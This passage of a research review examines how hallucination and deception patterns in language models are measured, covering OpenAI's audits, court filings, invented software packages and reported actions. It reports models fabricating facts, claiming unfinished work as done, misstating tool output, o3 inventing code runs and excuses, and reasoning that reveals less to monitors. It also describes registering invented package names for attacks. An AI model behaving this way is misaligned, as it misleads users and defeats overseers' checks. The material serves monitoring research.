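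The low rates are less certain than the high one. With about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 11.0 per 100,000 is only about 22 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would produce about 20 false alarms, so most of those 22 could be mistakes. The rise to 35.2 is harder to explain that way, unless the grader made more mistakes on GPT-5.4's replies.

According to the study, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had run it then. In the simulation, the new pattern appeared in answers to questions from people's earlier conversations with GPT-5.

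The simulation did much worse for GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations a second time. Most of the error remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain it. The likely cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that ran ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since addressed. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation could easily have missed it, because at the forecast rate a run of 200,000 replies would contain only three or four examples.

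### Changes in the known types

Seven of the categories concern false or overstated statements. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | a statement presented as true although the reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | a claim to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
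| Concealed uncertainty | uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | misstated tool output or invented results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claimed experiences | claims of first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | a claim to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
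| Calculator hacking | a calculation in the browser that the model treats as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, while fabricated facts rose by 20% and claims of background work fell by about half. If no reply belongs to two categories, lying about tools grew from 7% to 19% of the errors in the table. A filter that was weak on this type would have lost recall even if no new patterns had appeared, as in the earlier example of a changing mix. Lying about tools, a familiar type, added about six times as many errors as the return of calculator hacking, the newest type.

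For one of these comparisons, the researchers had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts into their registered plan as 74 instead of 267.7, which would have made the rate appear to more than quadruple. They found the mistake after looking at the results and corrected it, although the correction made their own method look worse.

Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, weekly rates within one release varied more than the average rate did from one release to the next, though the largest changes came with new releases. OpenAI updated the standing instructions it gives its models during these periods, so the weekly changes don't necessarily come from users. An operator who measures the mix of errors only in the week after launch may therefore have an outdated figure a month later.

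Over the three newer releases, the simulation's forecasts tracked the real rates closely (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. But most of that correlation could come from the large, stable differences between common and rare categories. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer to the real rate on 11 of the 20 categories. Its advantage was clearer among categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on eight of 11.

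Williams and colleagues also tried to predict changes from an older set of tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older tests seven times. Guessing would be right six or seven times. Developers build these tests, like most filters, from past failures, and in this sample the tests barely helped predict whether a new model would fail more or less often.

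### The rarest pattern the study could find

The audit of GPT-5.4's real replies found no new type. How much this means depends on the size of the sample, which was about 700,000 replies. Before looking, the researchers had decided that a new type needed at least ten examples in the sample. They also wanted at most a 5% chance that any of up to ten new types would fall short of that number by bad luck, which allows 0.5% for each type. If a type occurs in a share $\theta$ of all replies, and $K$ is the number of examples in the sample, the condition is

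$$P(K < 10) \;\leq\; \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

The smallest share that meets this condition is 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the sample contains 20 examples on average. The average has to be twice the minimum because the actual number varies by chance, as this table shows:

| Average number of examples | Rate per 100,000 replies | Chance of at least ten examples |
|---|---|---|
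| 5 | 0.71 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 54% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 93% |
| 20 | 2.86 | 99.5% |

Even at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a service that gave 100 million answers a day would produce nearly 2,900 examples of a pattern daily. The earlier models had samples of about 200,000, for which the same rule gives a limit of 10 per 100,000. Calculator hacking at GPT-5.2's rate would barely have reached that limit.

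OpenAI gives a lower figure in its summary of the study, saying that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. That is the minimum rate for seeing a behaviour at all, and finding it reliably requires a higher one. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at the minimum rate would occur three or four times on average, with a less than 1% chance of occurring ten or more times.

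The calculation also assumes that the audit always finds a new type if the sample contains ten or more examples. Williams and colleagues state this assumption, but their only evidence for it is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, a fairly common pattern they already knew about. If the audit found only 80% of the types with at least ten examples, the chance of missing a type at the limit would be about 20%, not 0.5%. A related result casts some doubt on the assumption. When OpenAI removed categories from the instructions of its monitor for coding agents, the monitor gave fewer than half of the serious cases in those categories their usual serious rating.

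The audit searches for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, so it also does not cover every kind of hallucination. Suppose a new model began to invent dosages for a recently approved drug, with no sign in its reasoning that it was inventing them. That would be a new pattern for most filters, but the audit might well miss it because it would look like an ordinary mistake.

The sample also leaves out much of what people do with these models. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only the "Thinking" versions. It excludes Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI employees, the coding tool Codex, other companies' software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file. Traffic from most businesses that run their own filter would therefore be excluded. Conversations with attached files probably contain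 many intrinsic hallucinations, because users often attach a document and ask about it.

Two further experiments extended the method beyond this sample. One used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a test can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Realistic tool responses matter a great deal when testing for false action reports, because a model has more chances to misreport a failed search if searches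 sometimes fail.

The other experiment replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outside researchers could therefore run a rougher version of the same search on any company's models. But they usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which many of the categories depend on. Without the reasoning, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

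### When a type counts as new

Whether the study found a new type also depends on how broad the existing categories are, because it counts a type as new only if it fits none of them. A reviewer could reasonably have put calculator hacking under "lying about tools", which covers any misstated tool output or invented result, and the number of new types would then have been zero instead of one.

Narrower categories could have produced a higher number. "Fabricated facts" might include invented court rulings, drug trials and quotations. A filter trained only on the court rulings could miss the other two, but all three belong to one category that was on the list from the start. Likewise, the published rates don't show whether the rise in lying about tools consists of more errors of the old kinds or comes mostly from a single new behavior in GPT-5.4.

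The study's count is therefore best read as the number of new broad categories, which are usually wider than a hallucination pattern in the sense used here. Even for broad categories, one event is weak evidence about frequency. If new categories appear at random, a count of one is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 over a period of the same length, so they could be rare or could appear with nearly every release.

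A filter responds to the features of an answer, not its category. It might catch a type that is new to the researchers' list because the wording resembles older errors, and miss a variant of a type that has been listed for years. An operator would have to run the filter on the new examples to find out which ones it catches. Williams and colleagues didn't test a separate filter this way.

### Later models

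OpenAI has continued to publish results for some of the same categories. Some rates were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, and others were lower. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects false alarms. It removes identifying details from conversations before grading them, and it thinks this may have confused the grader more often for one model than for the other.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no calculator hacking in simulation. OpenAI also reports that concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresented work by about 30%, and that an audit found no new class of misaligned behaviour. The first result is encouraging, but the earlier simulation of GPT-5.4 missed about 95% of calculator hacking, so confirmation from real traffic would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI has since changed the simulation, so it couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what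 happened after release.

The two decreases are tentative as well. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of tests. With nine categories of misaligned behaviour, as in Williams and colleagues' list, about one would appear to change by chance. OpenAI also reports that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision. When most flags in a category are false alarms, a real change in the model's behaviour changes the measured rate only slightly.

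For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff instead of ordinary conversations. It reports that 13.6% of Astra's tasks were flagged for low-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that deception and concealed uncertainty decreased. These figures aren't comparable with the ChatGPT rates because the tasks, categories and grader all differ. OpenAI also increased the number of categories from 6 to 11, saying it wanted to be more comprehensive. The list could have grown because old categories were split or neglected ones were added, so its length doesn't show whether agents misbehaved in new ways.

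Changes in what models disclose in their reasoning also make long-term comparisons difficult. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A grader that counts a fabricated fact only when the reasoning reveals it would then find fewer of them, even if the model fabricated just as many, so a falling rate in this category wouldn't necessarily mean a more honest model. Tests in which the truth is known in advance avoid this problem. In one, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final answer ten times as often as Astra did. The test is much narrower than a sample of real traffic, but its result doesn't depend on what the model discloses in its reasoning.

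OpenAI measures ordinary factual errors separately. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. One set resembles real, fact-heavy conversations, another contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and the third comes from conversations that users had flagged for errors. All three are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The results also count all factual errors together, so a new pattern could become more common while the total fell.

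The set of flagged conversations offers one hint about how errors change. OpenAI used it to test the first version of GPT-5.6 Sol, counting both replies with any factual error and replies that repeated the exact error the user had flagged. Sol made slightly fewer errors in total than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often, so many of its remaining errors differed from those users had reported. This is partly expected, since wrong answers often vary between attempts, and a different wrong date is not a new pattern. Still, a list of reported errors became outdated faster than the model's overall error rate on the same prompts fell.

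### Complaints in app reviews

People outside the companies can study users' complaints. For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, written between 2022 and 2024. About 350,000 contained words such as "chatbot" or "generated". A second search, for phrases such as "made up" or "wrong info", reduced these to 20,000. A program ranked them by how likely they were to report a hallucination, and two researchers read 1,000 of them. The researchers confirmed 350 reports and sorted them into seven types. The most common were incorrect facts (38%), nonsensical or irrelevant output (25%) and fabricated information (15%), such as a recipe app that invented a spice called "solar-salt". The other 22% covered self-contradiction, lapses in the AI's persona, malformed images and endless repetition.

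Several of these types, such as repetition or a sudden change of tone, aren't hallucinations in the sense used here. The types also overlap. Massenon and colleagues labelled a picture of a five-legged dog as fabricated information, although malformed images have their own category. They labelled a poem that repeated "cat" ten times as nonsense, which they define to include repetitive output, although endless repetition is also a separate type. Finding out whether malformed images are becoming more common would require more consistent labels.

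The estimate by Massenon and colleagues that 1.75% of the 20,000 filtered reviews report a hallucination is also hard to interpret. They read only 1,000 of the reviews, found 350 reports, and divided by 20,000. In one place they describe the 1,000 as a random sample from each kind of app, which would put the share at 35%, or about 7,000 reviews. Elsewhere they describe them as the 1,000 highest-ranked reviews, which would make 350 a minimum, since the other 19,000 may contain many more. They also give the ranking program a precision of 0.65, although they confirmed only 35% of the reviews it selected.

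The bigger problem for finding new patterns is that they selected reviews using a list of phrases that reflects the kinds of error they already had in mind. A user who described an unfamiliar error in unfamiliar words would probably not appear among the 20,000. Users can also report only what they notice. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a sum and got the right answer would have had no reason to complain about calculator hacking. The results aren't broken down by year, so they don't show whether any type appeared or disappeared during the three years.

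The reviews offer some evidence that a new kind of product can bring its own types of error. As expected, complaints about malformed images occurred only in reviews of apps that generate images and avatars, and complaints about lapses in persona only in reviews of conversational apps. In the OpenAI study, by contrast, the product stayed much the same and a new model brought the new pattern. A filter built for chatbots would have no examples of the errors specific to a new kind of product.

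### Summaries of hospital records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues. They counted errors in Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, in a group of seven American hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries and drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

Bodanki and colleagues built a detector that splits a summary into individual pieces of information and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, then compared it with doctors' judgements on 295 pieces of information from five others. The detector and the doctors agreed on 286 of these (96.95%). In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 pieces as hallucinations. Yesil Science concludes that the summarization tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts.

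That conclusion treats every flag as correct. If the true hallucination rate were near 12%, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the doctors about 88% of the time, so 96.95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The five summaries would then have contained about 35 hallucinations. The detector's recall was about 74% if all nine disagreements were missed hallucinations, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong if all nine were false alarms. The tool clearly made many errors in either case, but the exact rate is uncertain, particularly because the 295 pieces came from only five summaries and errors within one summary may be related.

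The validation also gives little protection against error patterns that the detector's makers hadn't seen. An error that occurs in one summary out of 50 has about a 49% chance of being absent from both the 30 development summaries and the five validation summaries, but would occur in about 13 of the remaining 671. If the detector missed those errors, the 11.79% would not include them, and the comparison with the doctors would not reveal the omission.

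## Case records: court filings, references, software packages and reported actions

Published cases include details that OpenAI's rates leave out, such as what a model invented and which check would have caught it. Courts are the richest source, because judges look up the authorities that lawyers cite and put their findings in writing. Other records cover references in reports and papers, names of software packages, and models' claims about their own actions. Most of these records exist because somebody noticed an error, so they are little help in estimating how often models err.

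### Court filings

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It sorts the errors mainly into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented authorities.

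One filing can contain all three types of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in June 2023, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

The simplest check looks up each citation in a collection of court decisions. It can find an invented case, but it misses most false quotations and misrepresentations because they usually cite a real one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, divide the errors into more types and measure how well language models with search tools find them. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. Another 300 items are older models' statements about what a case decided. The table gives the recall of GPT-5, the best-scoring model with search tools.

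| Error | What can reveal it | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | looking up the citation | over 80% |
| The case name and the citation belong to different cases | comparing the two | over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | a copy with the official page breaks | 52.8% |
| The quotation isn't in the decision | searching the decision's text | 95.2% |
| The decision doesn't say what the brief claims | reading the decision | 83.2% |

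Every model failed on page numbers, largely because free collections often lack the official page breaks. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, with a precision of 40.8% on a dataset in which about a quarter of the citations contained an error. Ordinary briefs probably contain far fewer errors, so its precision on them would probably be lower. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% but found only 62.8% of the errors.

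Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the reference collection. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A missing entry is weak evidence that a case is invented, especially if the case is obscure.

Charlotin listed 50 decisions dated November 4 to 17, 2025. Eighteen involve only fabricated material, 21 involve both fabricated material and other errors, and 11 involve only other errors. A lookup could therefore have flagged at most 39 of the 50, and even a perfect one would have missed errors in 32. If a flag leads someone to read the whole brief, they may find the other errors in the 21 mixed cases, but the lookup would flag nothing in the remaining 11.

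*Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal in Texas, belongs with the 11. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in one reply brief. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to real decisions, such as *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, and the other misquoted the opponent's brief. A lookup would have found all of those decisions. Searching their text would have exposed the fabricated quotations, but not a claim that a decision reversed a sanction when it had upheld one.

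Partly correcting an error can make it harder to detect. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which lawyers admitted revising a brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that checks quotations would have flagged the first version but passed the second.

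An invented case can pass a database lookup. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image. They have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

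### Whether the mixture has shifted

Some judges think that fake cases are giving way to subtler errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote that the errors now often consist of invented quotations or misstated law attributed to real decisions, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases. This is an experienced judge's impression and is not based on a count of errors.

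The available counts point weakly in the same direction. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a data project based on Charlotin's entries, found fabricated cases or citations in 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025. In the two weeks of November described above, 27 of the 34 American decisions (79%) involved fabricated material. With so few decisions, the difference could be due to chance, and the two counts may not group errors in the same way. False quotations and misrepresentations were also there from the start, in *Mata*. The record therefore contains both fabrications and errors that a lookup can't find, and the share of the second kind may be growing.

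A clear shift in the database could have causes other than the models. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute, but checking what it says takes much longer, so the early entries probably underrepresent real cases that were misrepresented. If clerks now check quotations more often, the share of false quotations in the database will rise even if the filings haven't changed. Better lookup tools would have a similar effect, because lawyers who use them will remove invented cases before filing but leave the other errors.

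The total number of cases is also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but some of it may disappear as older decisions reach the database. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases in the database as of October 10. The database grew by 150 over the next six weeks, and only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older.

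Case counts don't track model error rates closely. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, and counted citations that matched no real case or had the wrong case name. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Vaquill counts four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the default, and 207 in 2025. By then, more lawyers were using AI and more courts were looking for its mistakes.

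The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. Obscure cases are harder to look up, so a check that worked well on the older models' citations may raise more false alarms on the newer models' citations.

Nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate a rate. The number of cases is uncertain too. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The UNC librarian who compared them found it "somewhat chilling" that all three include only people who were caught and then written about by a court.

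The records contain even less information about causes. Vaquill found that only 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers name the AI tool. In an earlier set, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found a tool named in 34 of 114 cases. In that set, 90% of the law firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, which may have more to do with how much time they have for checking than with the models they use. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that inclusion in the British list doesn't establish that anyone used AI. Without knowing the tool and its version, nobody can connect a new kind of error in the filings to the release of a new model.

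### References in reports and papers

Outside legal filings, a false reference may be invented, or it may cite a real source with the wrong title, author or date. A reader can still find the real source with some effort. Auditors often count both kinds as hallucinations, so the combined total can look worse than the separate figures.

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 references accurately pointed to real sources. GPTZero sells software that checks references, so it has an interest in finding errors, but it published its verdict on every reference. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the Financial Times also verified inaccuracies in KPMG's report.

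GPTZero matched 28 of the other 40 references in KPMG's report to real sources with altered details, usually a paraphrased title. The remaining 12 were too vague to match with confidence. One read only "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." GPTZero didn't establish that any of the 45 sources was wholly invented.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the claims in the report. Combining its two lists gives this table:

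| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, altered details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A filter that blocked every altered reference would have removed 11 sources that do support their claims, and passed two accurate references that don't. The numbers are too small to show that accurate references are worse, but they do show that an accurate reference is a poor sign of an accurate claim. (GPTZero was also lenient with the five. It noted a wrong author or year for three of them.)

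The unsupported claims were probably the more serious problem for KPMG's readers. The report described AI agents that predict disruptions at a Japanese railway company, but the best match for its reference is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. As with the claim checks discussed earlier, a checker has to read the source to find this. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI tool for examples of companies using agents and the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. That would explain why so many of the errors are in the same direction, but confirming it would require KPMG's working files.

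Altered details alone don't prove AI use. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten human citation errors in briefs written before ChatGPT. GPTZero bases its case on the pattern of errors, since nearly every title in the list is a paraphrase and a person would be unlikely to make that mistake 40 times. GPTZero says its software catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but it raises more false alarms because it flags anything it can't verify online. Company web pages often move or vanish, so such a filter will wrongly flag many old but honest references.

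GPTZero has also audited research papers. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that GPTZero had found more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS. The conference accepts thousands of papers, most with dozens of references, so 100 is a tiny share, but it is notable that reviewers who know the literature let them through. GPTZero counts altered versions of real citations as hallucinated, so we can't tell from the total how many of the cited papers don't exist. An audit of one conference or one report can't show whether invented or altered citations are becoming more common.

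### Software packages

Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the download normally fails, so this kind of hallucination is one of the easiest to check.

Invented software packages are also one of the few kinds of case with a large controlled study. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages they recommended against the registries. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the roughly 40,000 programming questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and from text written by language models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474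 different package names.

Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Checking whether answers agree would therefore miss many of these errors, as it does with repeated wrong answers to trivia questions. A list of known false names can't catch the names that never come back, because it can't include them in advance.

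A list of invented package names works best against the model and the questions that produced it. A new model may invent different names, and so may the old one when people ask it about a new library. If a programmer later publishes a real package under a listed name, the filter will block it until someone updates the list.

Checking the registry itself avoids both of these problems but creates another, because anyone can register an unused name, usually within minutes. *PackMonitor* describes how an attacker could query popular models, collect the names they invent most often, and publish harmful code under those names. The 43% of invented names that recur every time make good targets. Once the package exists, the lookup accepts the same model output it would have rejected before, and the download succeeds.

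*Importing Phantoms* (2025) deals with this by also checking dates. It counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends, since the model couldn't have learned about it. If the training cut-off isn't public, the paper uses 90 days before the model's release. This rule makes sense for a model that works from memory, but a model with a search tool can find a genuine new package, which the rule would wrongly flag. The rule would also miss a harmful package registered in 2025 if a model trained on data up to 2026 produced the same false name, because the package predates that model's cut-off.

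Lookups also raise false alarms when they count modules from Python's standard library as missing packages. These modules come with Python, so programmers don't need to download them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured the effect on eight models, whose hallucination rate in Python was 32.3% without a correction for the standard library and 24.7% with it. One small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recommended 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 didn't exist.

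The corrected rate of 24.7% is close to the 21.7% that Spracklen and colleagues found for open models, but the two studies used different models and questions, so the similarity doesn't show that the rate has stayed the same. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that earlier research found large differences by model, size and programming language. Measuring a trend would require running the same questions on successive models, as Liu and colleagues did with legal prompts.

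The form of the error also depends on the programming language. In Go, programmers usually name a package by its web address, so models invent addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that in one small model's output, more than half of the addresses on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, led nowhere. The site was real but the rest of the address was wrong, so a filter that checked only whether the site exists would have passed them. One string outside the usual address formats, the placeholder "your package name", did exist.

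### Reported actions

A false report of an action often leaves no trace to check later, unlike a false package name, which anyone can look up. The best-known investigation of such reports is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without any tool for running code, so any claim to have run code was false. The model often said that it had run Python code anyway, and once said that it had done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

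In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number that wasn't prime and falsely said that it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out the error, the model made up two more actions to explain it, saying first that it had miscopied the number and later that it had lost the original because it had closed the program.

Anyone with a computer could test whether the number was prime. That test exposes the wrong answer but not the false claim to have run a program, which would have passed if the model had happened to guess a real prime. A second check compares the claim with the list of tools the model has. With no code tool on the list, every claim to have run code is false, even if the answer is right.

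When a model has the tool, the list of available tools can't show whether it did what it reported, so the filter needs a log of what the model did with the tool. A log that lists only which tools ran may not be enough, as calculator hacking showed.

The researchers went looking for such claims, partly with a second model that steered conversations towards them, so the investigation doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. They found the claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, but this compares models at one time and doesn't show a trend. They also suggested several causes without testing which was right. OpenAI may have trained o3 with a code tool, so that it kept describing code runs when the tool was gone. OpenAI's systems also discard a reasoning model's earlier reasoning between turns, so a model asked how it got an answer may no longer have that information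 and may make up a plausible account.

If the first explanation is right, an operator could create this pattern by switching off a tool, without changing the model. A filter built while the tool was on would have learned from conversations in which "I ran the code" was usually true. The operator could fix this fairly easily by giving the filter a list of the tools that are on. The list won't help with claims about actions that need no tool. For example, a model may output "I reread the contract before answering" when the contract was already in its input, and no log entry would show whether it had gone back to it.

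## Tests of methods meant to catch unseen patterns

Several research groups have built detectors meant to keep working when the questions or the errors change, and have tested them mainly on new subjects and answer formats. None has run the more direct experiment suggested earlier, which removes a single pattern from the training data, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the detectors catch new patterns.

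### Continuing the conversation

If a model has invented an answer, it may contradict that answer later in the same conversation. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, turned this tendency into a detector called SpikeScore. After the model answers a question, a program sends it 19 follow-up messages, such as "Great! Continue." and "Reflect on what you've said so far." SAPLMA, the probe described earlier, scores the original answer and each later reply. If $s_k$ is the score at turn $k$, then

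$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \,\lvert s_{k+1} - 2s_k + s_{k-1} \rvert$$

Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give a value of 1.3, while a steady climb through 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0. The formula therefore detects sudden reversals and ignores slow drift. In one published dialogue, two guests share 14 cookies equally, and the model first answers that each gets 5. When asked to break the problem down, it corrects this to 7. One turn later it goes back to 5, saying that some cookies might be saved.

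Deng and colleagues trained the probe on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five, then repeated this for each dataset. The datasets cover trivia, commonsense, reading comprehension and mathematics. The table gives average AUROC on the datasets the detector wasn't trained on.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, first answer only | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
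| Perplexity, first answer only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Largest jump in perplexity | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore (largest jump in SAPLMA) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The follow-up conversation raised SAPLMA's AUROC by about 0.2, roughly what other probes lost in the transfer experiments. It also improved detection by perplexity, which needs no training, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular probe. Results still depended on the training data. Training on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, gave the best result on every model (0.82 to 0.86), while the weakest combinations of model and training set scored about 0.70.

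SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe, a classifier that tracks how activations change between layers, is harder to trust. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICR Probe averaged 0.74 in SpikeScore's tests on datasets it hadn't trained on. In OpenHalDet it scored only 0.52 to 0.65 on five of the same six datasets, even though Li and colleagues trained it on each one. All four of SpikeScore's authors also worked on OpenHalDet, so the difference probably comes from how they set up the method, not from who ran it. Since one detector's score can vary this much between two studies, a lead of 0.04 or less is weak evidence that SpikeScore is better.

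A second test used systems that answer from retrieved documents. The detectors were trained only on CoQA, without retrieval, and then tested on RAGTruth. SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.85, while SAPLMA alone reached 0.59 to 0.63. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier RAGTruth results, because the models wrote new answers from passages they had retrieved themselves.

Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let $X$ be the SpikeScore of a random hallucination and $Y$ that of a random correct answer. Suppose that the average of $X$ is at least twice that of $Y$, that the standard deviation of $X$ is at most 2.5 times that of $Y$, and that the standard deviation of $Y$ is at most 0.2 times its average. Then

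$$P(X > Y) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1 + (2.5^2 + 1)\times 0.2^2} \approx 0.775$$

The left side is the AUROC, but this does not guarantee performance on a new kind of error, because the three conditions were measured on the same six datasets and might not hold elsewhere. If a model gives the same wrong answer at every turn, there may be no jump to measure, and the first condition fails. Repeated errors are a likely weak spot for SpikeScore, as they are for methods that compare several answers. In all the published dialogues, the model wavered.

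Longer conversations don't solve this. Performance levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and then fell slightly, because the models began to contradict their correct answers too.

### Treating errors as unusual inputs

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when given a photograph of a horse. Researchers call the horse an out-of-distribution input, and they have developed many ways to detect such inputs. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two of these methods to language models.

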